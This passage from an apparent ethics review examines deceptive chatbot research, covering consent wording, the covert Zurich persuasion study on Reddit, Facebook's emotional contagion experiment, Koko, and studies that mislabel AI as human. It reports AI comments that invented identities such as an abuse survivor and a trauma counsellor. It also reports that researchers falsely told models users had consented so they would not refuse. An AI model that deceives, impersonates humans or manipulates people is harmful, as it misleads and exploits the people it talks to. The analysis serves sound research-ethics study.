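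These figures don't show how the notice affected the results, because every student received it. The same is true of Costello and colleagues' warning about inaccurate information, because it was part of the consent statement. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would need to randomise it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their disclosures.

In an exit survey, Jones and colleagues asked students whether the adviser had made mistakes or had been told to argue for wrong answers, and the students rated the two explanations almost equally likely. Even students whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations did so. These students had agreed to some deception and had just seen plenty of evidence of it, but they couldn't tell it from error. A vague notice may therefore have little effect on the results because it does so little to help people during the conversation,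 and its ethical value comes almost entirely from letting them decline to take part.

Telling people on the consent page that they may be misled can bias the sample. If distrustful people decline and trusting people stay, the study will probably overstate how easily a chatbot can influence the public. Researchers can roughly gauge the problem by reporting how many people left at the consent page and comparing that number with the figure for a similar study without the notice.

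### The economists' objection

Most experimental economists reject deception altogether, and many of their journals won't publish experiments that use it. These economists worry more about damage to other researchers' experiments than about the participant's autonomy. Economic experiments usually pay people according to their choices, so participants have to believe the stated rules. Someone who learns in a debriefing that one researcher lied to her may doubt the next one, and then her choices will partly reflect her guesses about the real rules.

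The objection is fairly strong for chatbot experiments because many laboratories recruit from the same websites. At the end of the session, Shen and colleagues told about a thousand Prolific users that the study was about hidden incentives. Some of those people will take part in other chatbot studies and may look for a hidden incentive there too.

Many economists accept withholding information from participants, as long as everything the researchers say is true. By that standard, hiding a chatbot's incentive may be acceptable, while Tang and colleagues' cover story is not. Economists can also study lies without telling any. For example, they can truthfully tell a participant that her adviser may earn more by giving her bad advice, and then see what the adviser tells her. Researchers could introduce a chatbot in the same way. Its lies would then break none of the stated rules, which largely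 meets the economists' objection. But the researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions, so they would be responsible for its lies in a way they aren't when a human adviser decides to lie.

Authorised deception could even protect the trust that economists care about. If every deceptive study carried a notice, participants would have good reason to believe studies without one. But nearly every laboratory would have to follow the rule, because a few that used cover stories without a notice could undermine that trust.

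### Whether anyone can consent to manipulation

Wendler's argument concerns deception, and manipulation raises a further difficulty. Consent matters because the person giving it has used her own judgment. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that judgment, so it may seem incoherent for her to use it to authorise being manipulated.

Asking for consent before the experiment starts removes part of the difficulty, because a volunteer can decide whether to talk to a manipulative chatbot before it has sent her any messages. Similarly, a patient's consent to a general anaesthetic is valid because she gives it while awake, even though the anaesthetic will leave her unable to consent to anything. People also agree to deception in ordinary life. Poker players accept that their opponents will bluff, and it would be odd for one to complain afterwards that a bluff had wronged her.

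A patient who agrees to anaesthesia knows what it will do and roughly how long it will last, and a poker player knows which lies the game allows. Her opponent may mislead her about his cards but may not slip her counterfeit chips. A volunteer who has agreed to "some deception" has no such limits. She might accept a chatbot that lies about physics but object strongly to one that exploits her fear of being alone. Her consent covers the second chatbot only if she knows what kind of influence it may use and which part of her life it concerns. The researchers can still hide which way it will push her.

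Participants also have the right to stop at any time, which is supposed to keep their consent valid throughout the session. In a manipulation study, though, they can use this right in practice only if they notice that something is wrong. Patients under anaesthetic can't use it at all, so an anaesthetist watches over them.

An experiment on "choice blindness" suggests that people often fail to notice when they are being misled. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI-written answers and pick the better one. In four of the 20 rounds, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants didn't object to 91% of these swaps. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine others described the swap only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed at the time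 and not mentioned it, and people probably care more about advice on their own lives than about unfamiliar text. Still, the right to stop is of little use to someone who recognises the problem only after the task is over. Manipulation studies therefore need limits that don't depend on the participant noticing, such as a fixed end to the conversation.

Approval given afterwards can't fully replace these protections. A participant may honestly say she didn't mind the manipulation, but if the chatbot won her trust, her approval may be an effect of the manipulation.

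Whether valid consent removes the process harm is disputed. One could argue that manipulation treats a person's reason as an obstacle even if she gave permission. The opposing view is that manipulation is wrong because it overrides a person's control over her own mind, and someone who sets the terms of a short experiment has exercised that control. The second view is more convincing for brief studies with clear limits, and it also explains why poker players accept bluffing. It offers little support for studies in which participants knew nothing of the manipulation, because they never set any terms. It also offers weaker support for long studies of companion chatbots, where people consent before any attachment has formed.

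None of this applies if researchers obtained the consent itself by deception. One of Davis's conditions for deceptive research is that researchers must not use deception to get people's cooperation. A cover story breaks this condition if it hides something that would have made a person refuse.

### A sample consent clause

O'Neil, in *Methodological and Inducement Manipulation*, complains that researchers too often neither frankly acknowledge nor defend their use of deception and selective withholding. A frank clause for a study of financial advice might read as follows:

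> This study tests how AI systems influence people. You will talk to a chatbot about a decision involving money. We may have instructed it to steer you towards a particular choice, and it may use false claims, flattery or pressure. We cannot tell you beforehand whether it will do this or which choice it favours. You may not notice the influence as it happens, so the chat will end automatically after ten minutes, and no choice you make in the study will cost you money. You can leave at any time and we will still pay you in full. When you finish or leave, we will send you the chatbot's instructions and correct its main false claims. We ask you not to act on its advice. You can then ask us to delete your data. An ethics committee has read the chatbot's instructions and agreed that this form describes every risk likely to affect your decision to take part. If you would rather not take part in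 a study that may mislead you, you can choose "No".

The clause states the topic and the kinds of influence but does not disclose the direction of that influence. The word "may" makes the clause true even for participants who get an ordinary assistant, which is why many economists could accept it.

The clause would probably reduce the chatbot's effect somewhat, since participants would look out for pressure. Researchers could measure the reduction in a study of a chatbot with a harmless goal, giving half the participants this clause and half a vaguer notice. The clause would be unsuitable for a study like Tang and colleagues', because people who expect a chatbot to steer them are more likely to spot an advertisement. If the ads are for ordinary products, a board could reasonably accept a shorter notice that the researchers may mislead participants about the study's purpose. In a study of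 loneliness, the clause would have to name loneliness and warn that the chatbot may encourage dependence. That would reduce the study's validity more, but it would let the people with most reason to refuse do so.

Some of the promises in this kind of consent form are hard to keep. Every conversation is different, so researchers have to check the transcripts to find the main false claims. They also need a way to reach people who close the browser, such as the recruitment website's messaging system. Many people also click through consent forms without reading them. A short question, such as whether the chatbot might say untrue things, would identify some of these people, and the researchers could explain the point again before the chat begins.

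The sentence about the ethics committee matters most, because the participant has to rely on it for everything the form leaves out. The committee should agree to that sentence only after reading the chatbot's instructions and a sample of test conversations. Researchers whose study is exempt from full review can't honestly include the sentence unless they ask the committee for this check anyway.

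## Experiments on people who do not know they are in one

People who sign even a vague consent form know they are in a study, and that knowledge may change how they behave. Some researchers therefore use no consent form and experiment on people going about their ordinary business online. The best-known case involving AI took place on Reddit, a large discussion site, between November 2024 and March 2025.

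### The Zurich study

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested how well language models persuade people who don't know an AI wrote what they are reading. They ran the test on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members, even though its rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI-generated text. Someone on the forum posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to the author of any comment that changes their mind. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method.

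The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, a further model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

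The researchers also falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably wanted to keep the model from refusing the task. Jones and colleagues similarly told a model that their students had consented to more than they had, but those students had at least agreed to take part in a study.

The draft says the researchers commented on 1,061 posts. The moderators put the total number of comments at about 1,700. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission.

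Many of these comments gave their supposed author an invented biography. The moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so they either missed these impersonations or thought them harmless. Jaidka and Ahmed, who used a language model to classify the comments, found first-person identity claims in 42.9% of them. That category includes claims to be a lawyer as well as claims to have survived abuse, so the share of serious impersonations is probably much lower.

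### The committee's advice and the disclosure

The researchers submitted the project to a faculty ethics committee at the university in April 2024, as one of four studies on reducing political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. These recommendations were not legally binding. The researchers did not inform participants beforehand and knowingly broke the forum's rules.

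The moderators add that the ethics committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it. The researchers cited a provision that lets a group apply before settling the details of each study. Their draft says the committee approved the study, but the committee apparently never reviewed the version they ran.

The university later denied responsibility for the project. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only after leaving (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). But the researchers cited the university's approval number when they wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended.

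The moderators filed a complaint and waited for the answer before telling users on 26 April. The university's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It said it had no power to prevent publication and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. A few days later the researchers decided not to publish, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. They also issued a full apology.

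Reddit banned the accounts, announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, and promised to get better at detecting fake accounts. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit still asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it already suspects a bot. The university opened an internal investigation, and its committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users, but she first had to establish whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible.

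### The researchers' defence and the replies

The researchers argued that the study needed people who were unaware of it. They wrote that participants who have consented can't show how users behave when a bad actor covertly tries to persuade them, and that earlier experiments had often relied on paid volunteers in artificial settings. They had also chosen a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views. Their accounts posted about 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments. The researchers thought the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, partly because platforms could use the findings to defend themselves against malicious campaigns.

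The point about unaware users is serious, because people who run real influence campaigns don't ask their targets for consent. The other points are weaker. Someone who posts on r/changemyview has agreed to hear counterarguments from people, which is very different from agreeing to hear invented testimony from a machine. The forum's total traffic also makes no difference to a woman who describes her own assault to a fictitious survivor.

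The moderators replied that nobody needed to experiment on unwilling people to learn that language models can manipulate. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without exposing the forum's users to anything. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the description of the study as low-risk. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes her as calling it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

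Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, was more open to such research. She told Ho that high social value can justify deception, but that researchers need to engage with the communities they study when they plan a project. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, said he felt violated but thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

The secrecy of the experiment and the lies in the comments are separate issues, though much of this argument treats them as one. The researchers could have kept the experiment secret and still instructed the models never to claim a personal history. The experiment would then have imitated a dishonest campaign less faithfully, but it would have avoided the worst of the manipulation. A reader can't check a stranger's account of being raped the way she can check an argument about teachers' pay, and she would be reluctant to try,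 out of decency.

### Would an American board have waived consent?

In the United States, an ethics board can waive informed consent if a study meets the conditions in 45 CFR 46.116(f), a section of the Common Rule. Five conditions apply to a study of this kind. They did not bind the researchers in Zurich, but they are useful for identifying exactly what was wrong with the study.

The research must involve no more than minimal risk. Most of the comments probably met this condition, because a reply about teachers' pay is about as risky as any other argument online. The comments about trauma probably didn't, because the researchers couldn't know who would read them or in what state of mind, and Reddit accepts users from the age of 13. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) that the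 trauma therapist persona would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category. She added that she might not have foreseen it if she had sat on the committee.

The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. Whether it was depends on how narrowly the research question is framed. Researchers who want to know how often unsuspecting members of this forum award deltas to AI comments can't ask each of them first. But there are ways to study how persuasive AI is in realistic conditions with people who have agreed to take part. A board should insist on the broader question, because otherwise researchers can meet the condition by writing secrecy into their question. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but that doesn't make asking impracticable.

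Researchers who use identifiable private information must show that the study would be impracticable without using it in identifiable form. A profile of someone's age, ethnicity, location and politics, attached to a username and a long posting history, might well be enough to identify them, though a lawyer could argue that public posts under a pseudonym are neither private nor identifiable. The profiles also barely helped. Personalised comments earned deltas in 18% of cases and generic ones in 17%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers couldn't have known this beforehand, but they could have run the generic version first and profiled people only if they still had a good reason to.

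The study most clearly fails the requirement that a waiver not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. The forum's rules entitled members to expect human partners, and many had joined for that reason. The waiver would have taken away their chance to refuse non-human partners, which the forum had expressly promised to keep out.

Finally, researchers must give participants additional relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate. The Zurich researchers informed the moderators, and the users learned of the study 40 days later, when the moderators announced it. By then some of them had held false beliefs about their conversation partner for more than five months. The researchers knew the username of everyone whose post they had answered, so they could have messaged each person. Hurst would have required such a debriefing as soon as possible, with a chance for people to withdraw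 their data.

An American board should therefore have refused the waiver for the study as the researchers ran it. It could have considered a smaller study that had the moderators' permission, used no profiles or invented biographies, excluded posts on sensitive subjects, and promptly sent each person a message.

### Facebook and Koko

Facebook caused a similar scandal in 2014, when its researchers and academics from Cornell published an experiment on emotional contagion. For one week in January 2012, they had removed some of the positive or negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed the users' mood. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand.

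The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, although few users probably understood it as permission for the company to adjust their emotions. Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the work because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published a statement of concern that users had not given informed consent and had no way to opt out. Facebook defended the research as important but, according to Swissinfo, admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

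Facebook exposed several hundred times as many people as the Zurich researchers did, but its intervention was milder. All the posts were genuine, users could still find the omitted posts on their friends' pages, and the company already used an algorithm to select what people saw. The Zurich researchers could not appeal to terms of service, because the forum's rules forbade what they were doing.

In January 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder of the peer support service Koko, announced that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft replies, which they could edit or send unchanged. Morris said that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone. Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write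 them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

Many readers understood him to mean that people in distress had unknowingly received AI-generated comfort. He replied that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge. Even on his account, Koko was testing a new intervention on people who had come for help, without outside ethics review. Koko's purpose was benign and a volunteer approved each message, whereas the Zurich comments came from a process designed to find the most persuasive text. But Koko's users were far more vulnerable than the average person arguing about politics, so Koko had at least as much reason as the Zurich researchers to ask for clear consent.

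### What the secrecy gained

The Zurich researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, which earned them about 3% of the time. If accurate, the result is alarming, and it came from unpaid people discussing their own opinions. However, several features of the design make it less informative than it looks.

The study had no group of users who knew about the AI, so it couldn't show how much difference not knowing made. This is a serious gap because the researchers justified the whole design by the need to keep users unaware. The comparison with human commenters also wasn't randomised. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI treatments but took the human figure from ordinary comments, written by people who differed in how much effort they made and whether they were trying to persuade.

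The researchers also discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If people tended to delete their posts after an unconvincing exchange, the remaining posts would exaggerate the AI's success. Posters award deltas publicly in a forum that values open-mindedness, so some may have given one without being persuaded. Nobody measured whether the new opinions lasted, and some of the posters may have been bots.

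The forum was also an unusual setting for a realistic test, because its members post there when they are willing to reconsider their views. A campaign would probably find most other audiences harder to persuade. The draft says that no user ever suspected AI, but the platform noticed more than its users did. The researchers told the forum that Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks.

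The realism of an experiment still matters. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, enrolled 3,160 participants in an eight-week experiment. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. Most people probably gave the covert chatbot few openings, while those in the open conversation had to hear its case. Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which assign people to openly persuasive conversations, likely overstate the political risk.

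Kalla's experiment supports the Zurich researchers' complaint that artificial experiments can give the wrong answer, because AI looked much less persuasive in the realistic setting than in the artificial one. But Kalla's participants had enrolled in the study. Other researchers had already found a fairer way to compare AI with people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, software randomly assigned consenting participants to a human or an AI partner as they arrived, without telling them which. The Zurich design added a real forum with its own customs. That has some scientific value, but hardly enough to justify deceiving a thousand people who had never agreed to be in a study.

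### Asking the community

Hurst argues that researchers who want to work in a community need the consent of its authorities, just as they would ask a school's administration before testing its pupils. On Reddit, those authorities are the moderators, who have taken on the duty of protecting the forum and know which topics attract people in distress. The moderators of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in.

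Moderators of an online community can't consent to an experiment on behalf of its users. They are volunteers whom the members usually haven't elected. They can refuse, though, and a refusal should normally settle the matter. If researchers avoid asking because they expect a refusal, they already understand that the community would object, which is a reason not to experiment on it.

Researchers' obligation to follow a platform's own rules is less clear. A company may forbid automated accounts partly to stop outsiders from finding out whether its algorithms discriminate or promote fraud. If ethics boards treated every term of service as binding, companies could block research into their own misconduct. A better test is whom the rule protects. The ban on undisclosed AI in r/changemyview protected the same people the researchers experimented on, so breaking it wronged those people. A rule that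 mainly protects the company from scrutiny deserves much less weight, although breaking it may still be illegal.

These judgments remain difficult even when the intervention is mild. In a later study, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards worth a dollar, with a line of praise or a note saying they had won a lottery. Some awards came from an account labelled as a bot, and others came from an account that appeared human but was automated in the same way. The London School of Economics approved the design, and the experiment ran from April 2025 to January 2026. The researchers avoided forums on politics and mental health, screened out sensitive posts, and decided against collecting more data because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone.

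This comes much closer to meeting the American conditions. But the praise was false in that software had chosen it at random, and one profile described its owner as a "longtime fan". Reddit no longer let outside programs give awards automatically, so the researchers had software operate the website as a person would. They planned to debrief recipients with a single public post on publication, arguing that recipients were unlikely to remember the award. That is reasonable for a compliment, but most recipients will never see the post. A short private message would have taken little effort and let people object.

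### Field studies with permission

Researchers could instead recruit an opt-in panel of forum users who agree that an AI may try to change their minds during their normal browsing at some point in the next six months. The volunteers would know what kinds of influence to expect but not when. Over several months most would probably stop looking for it, so they should behave more naturally than in a twenty-minute session. To avoid exposing anyone else, the researchers could use a browser extension that shows the AI's comments only to panel members. As with authorised deception, the volunteers may be more trusting than the people who decline.

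If a panel isn't feasible, moderators could pin a notice saying that researchers will post some AI-written comments over the next few months, and let members add their usernames to an exclusion list. Many members would miss the notice, and not opting out is much weaker than consenting. Notice with an opt-out would therefore be acceptable for an experiment like Oda and colleagues' awards, but not for one that uses emotional manipulation or invented trauma. If the moderators agreed, researchers could randomise which weeks and forums get the notice, which would test the Zurich researchers' assumption that any disclosure would ruin the experiment.

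A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report suggested asking forum members in advance whether, in general, they would accept deceptive posts for research that might help communities like theirs. The same reader proposed that researchers start their own forum with permissive rules, but suspected that too few people would join. Researchers would need to know if that were true. The Zurich experiment relied on trust that volunteers had spent years building, and members trusted the forum because its rules banned accounts like the researchers'.

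## Misleading participants about whether they are talking to a human or an AI

The Zurich researchers hid from Reddit users both the experiment and the fact that a machine was writing to them. In some other studies, participants have signed a consent form and know they are in a study, but they don't know, or are mistaken about, whether their chat partner is a person or a language model.

### Five ways to describe the partner

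| Design | What participants hear about their partner | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Partner disclosed | The truth | How does a chatbot influence people who know what it is? |
| Partner not mentioned | Nothing | Who has more influence, humans or AI, when people have to guess? |
| "May be either" | It could be a human or an AI | Can people tell the two apart, and who has more influence on people who are wondering? |
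| AI presented as human | A false claim that it is a person | What could an AI achieve by posing as a human? |
| Human presented as AI ("Wizard of Oz") | A false claim that it is a machine | How would people treat a machine that doesn't exist yet, or one whose every word the researchers control? |

The first three designs involve no false statement about the partner. Researchers need the last two mainly to separate the effect of a message from the effect of who people think wrote it. To do that, they have to show the same text to two groups under different labels, so one group must get a false label.

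Telling participants that their partner may be either a human or an AI allows nearly the same comparison as saying nothing, and it gives them more information. The drawback is that they may spend the conversation trying to work out which one they are talking to.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four single-blind experiments, in which the researchers chose not to tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers, most of them at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. Software randomly assigned each arriving participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about something neutral.

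The human persuaders were an unusually strong group. Besides 132 ordinary Prolific workers, they included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the policy issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching with the same AI, and remained 4.1 points behind it. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human.

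In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. The donations were real money and went to a genuine charity, but nobody could lose more than the £1 the researchers had just given them. An Oxford departmental committee and the Institute's research assurance board approved the research, and all participants gave informed consent.

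The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they thought their partner was human, because most people took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. That is a good reason in the first three experiments, but a weaker one in the donation experiment, where each person had only one session and could have been asked at the end.

I doubt that participants were fully blind to whether they were talking to an AI. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like than the normal one, so they evidently noticed some of this. Many of those who faced the normal AI had probably guessed what it was, and if so, the secrecy contributed little to the main result. Participants could all have been told truthfully in the consent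 form that their partner might be human or AI, and I suspect this would have done little harm to the experiment.

### A study that revealed the AI afterwards

For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people recruited through Prolific. According to the ethics statement, the researchers disclosed after the experiment that the partner was a language model, but according to the appendix, participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI system. The on-screen instructions told them they would talk to "another participant". This wording may be left over from a version of the software that pairs two humans, but any participant who had been told about the AI and then read the instructions would have had conflicting information.

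The confusion matters more because 106 of the conversations were about a decision in the participant's own life, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The model argued against whichever way the participant leaned, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Like Jones and colleagues, the researchers told the model that the user had signed a waiver accepting deception. The paper quotes one persuasive phrase, "an ER doctor told me", which is obviously invented when it comes from a chatbot but quite believable from another participant.

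An ethics board that reads only the protocol will miss a contradiction like this one, so it should ask to see the screens in the order participants will see them.

### When the label changes the result

Researchers have a scientific reason to hide whether the partner is a human or an AI only if knowing would change the result. Knowing seems to make little difference when the partner uses factual arguments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o try to talk 955 people out of conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Certainty fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

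The researchers never said that the expert was human, but they designed the interface to make that plausible. In the "expert" group, 45% of participants later wrote about their partner as a person and 21% suspected it was an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. MIT's committee judged the study exempt and minimal risk, which is reasonable because the chatbot argued for well-supported conclusions. Still, calling the chatbot an "expert" was arguably a bigger lie than calling it "human" would have been, because people have a reason to defer to an expert.

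Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label made no practical difference to persuasion either. In at least one exception, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they do so despite being perceived as AI, which implies that this perception makes them less persuasive. Overall, though, researchers can usually measure how well an AI argues while telling participants that it is an AI.

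In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany exchanged answers to a series of questions with a supposed partner. Some stuck to small talk, while others answered increasingly personal questions. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by six students in a laboratory or by PaLM 2, a Google model, in the role of six invented students. The researchers labeled AI text as human for some participants and human text as AI for others.

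The researchers took several steps to make participants believe they were talking to a live person. Participants sat in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds while the software appeared to search for a partner, and random delays made it seem as if someone was typing. The experiment ran only between four and nine in the evening, when a live partner would be plausible.

When participants believed they were talking to a human about personal matters, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-picture scale). The AI's answers contained more language about the self, emotions and relationships, which probably explains much of this. Labelling the AI as an AI reduced closeness slightly, but closeness still grew by about a point during the labelled conversations. The wording of the replies also matters. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka,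 Mühl and colleagues (2026) found that people's reactions depended on how good and how human-like the answers seemed.

This puts ethics boards in an awkward position, because researchers have a better scientific reason to keep the false label in studies of intimacy, where participants are most likely to mind it. In studies of factual persuasion, the label makes so little difference that researchers can easily give it up.

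### Turing tests

In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a human and an AI at the same time and has to say which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes to do this. When they instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. People therefore can't be relied on to recognize an AI posing as a human, even when they are trying to.

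The deception in such a test is fairly easy to justify because the judge agrees to the uncertainty, knowing that one partner is an AI that will try to fool her. The human partner has also agreed to let a stranger decide whether they are human.

Judges in a Turing test consent to being misled about whether their partner is human, but to little else. They haven't agreed to let the AI use that deception to extract their secrets or talk them out of a decision. Judges are also suspicious throughout, so the test can't show how people treat a partner they have no reason to doubt.

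Persuasion researchers could still borrow the format. They could tell each participant that she will discuss a policy with two partners, one of them an AI, and reveal which was which as soon as she finishes. They would not have to lie, and because everyone talks to both partners, they could compare how the same person responds to each.

### When the "human" is an AI

A person who confides in someone she thinks is a fellow student believes that the other student is confiding in her too. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to reveal more when their partner's answers revealed more, so made-up disclosures may have led them to share real personal information. Participants then played a game in which they could entrust money to their partner, and nearly half sent the maximum.

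A participant may feel foolish when she learns the truth, and she may be slower to trust the next stranger who opens up to her online. The researchers limited this harm by excluding people with mental health problems and by matching heterosexual participants with partners of the same gender to avoid romance. The exchange also lasted only about fifteen minutes.

The debriefing is harder to defend. Kleinert and colleagues collected data from 3 March to 12 June 2024 and emailed participants the truth two weeks after data collection ended, which is later than even the American psychologists' rule allows. Someone who took part on the first day could have believed for nearly four months that she had shared something personal with a real student. The researchers presumably worried that students would warn each other, but they could have run the study in short batches and debriefed each batch, or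 explained everything at the end of each session and asked participants not to pass it on.

The consent form was also part of the deception, because it told participants whether their partner would be a human or an AI. A participant who would never have discussed her private life with a machine had no chance to refuse. The form could have said that some partners were students and others were AI systems playing students. That would have weakened the manipulation of the label, but the researchers could still have compared the students' text with the AI systems' text.

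Romance scams, which begin with a fake courtship, are a more extreme case. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in these scams, each participant chatted with an AI and with a member of the research team. The researchers then revealed that the partner called "Jairam" was the AI. That covered only part of what a participant might want to know about the relationship, since the human partner was working for the study.

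### When the "AI" is a person

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person operates a machine that appears to work on its own. Designers have long used it to test machines they couldn't yet build. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), participants in three laboratory experiments answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. The researchers used the method to keep the two machines' scripts consistent. The questions covered money, family and intimate relationships, and, in the last experiment, physical and mental health.

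When participants think they are talking to an AI but a human is reading what they say, the harm is a breach of confidence. *Self-Disclosure to AI* (2024) argues that people may lower their defences with an AI because they see it as neutral and non-judgmental. Consistent with this, the survey in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that deep disclosure to AI went along with seeing it as non-human. People who see it that way may worry less about being judged, but confiding in a chatbot may instead have changed how they rated it. Kleinert and colleagues' participants wrote shorter answers when they thought they were talking to an AI, but for people who do speak more freely to one, the deception leads them to tell a person what they meant to tell only a machine.

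Debriefing can correct a participant's belief that an AI was human, but if a person was secretly playing the AI, it can't undo what the participant told that person. Deleting the transcript helps, although the person will still remember what was said.

The main justification for having a hidden person play the AI has also weakened. Researchers once needed that person because no machine could hold the conversation, but now a language model usually can. Exact control over the wording is still a legitimate reason, but if the lines are scripted, software may be able to play them without anyone listening. One advantage of a human operator is that a person who hears a participant describe suicidal thoughts can stop the study at once.

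Researchers could prevent most of the breach by adding one sentence to the consent form: "Members of the research team may read or listen to your conversation, during it or afterwards." This is true of nearly any chatbot study and doesn't reveal who is producing the replies. Participants might be a little less candid, but the researchers would lose only disclosures they had no permission to hear.

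The same problem can occur without a false label. In the study of expert persuaders, the coaching tool let debaters reread their earlier conversations, annotated with how much each participant's opinion had changed. A participant who thought her partner was a chatbot might be surprised to learn that a debating champion later studied her replies. Kleinert and colleagues told the students in their laboratory that a partner in the same room would receive their answers. They later showed six of those students' answers to more than two hundred strangers, with invented names and home towns. People whose words are reused in this way need to agree to that wider use as well.

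### How people react to the truth

There is little direct evidence on how participants feel when they learn they were wrong about whether their partner was human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the follow-up questions after the reveal covered how convinced people had been that the AI was human and what they had liked most and least, but not whether they minded being misled.

Indirect evidence suggests that many participants would mind being misled, at least where emotions are involved. *The AI empathy paradox* reports that a team led by Joshua Wenger let people choose between an empathetic reply from a human and one from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, even though people who said they preferred human replies rated the AI's as more empathetic once they saw them. Kleinert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred AI replies to an emotional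 situation until they realised the replies came from an AI. Koko's co-founder reported a similar reversal.

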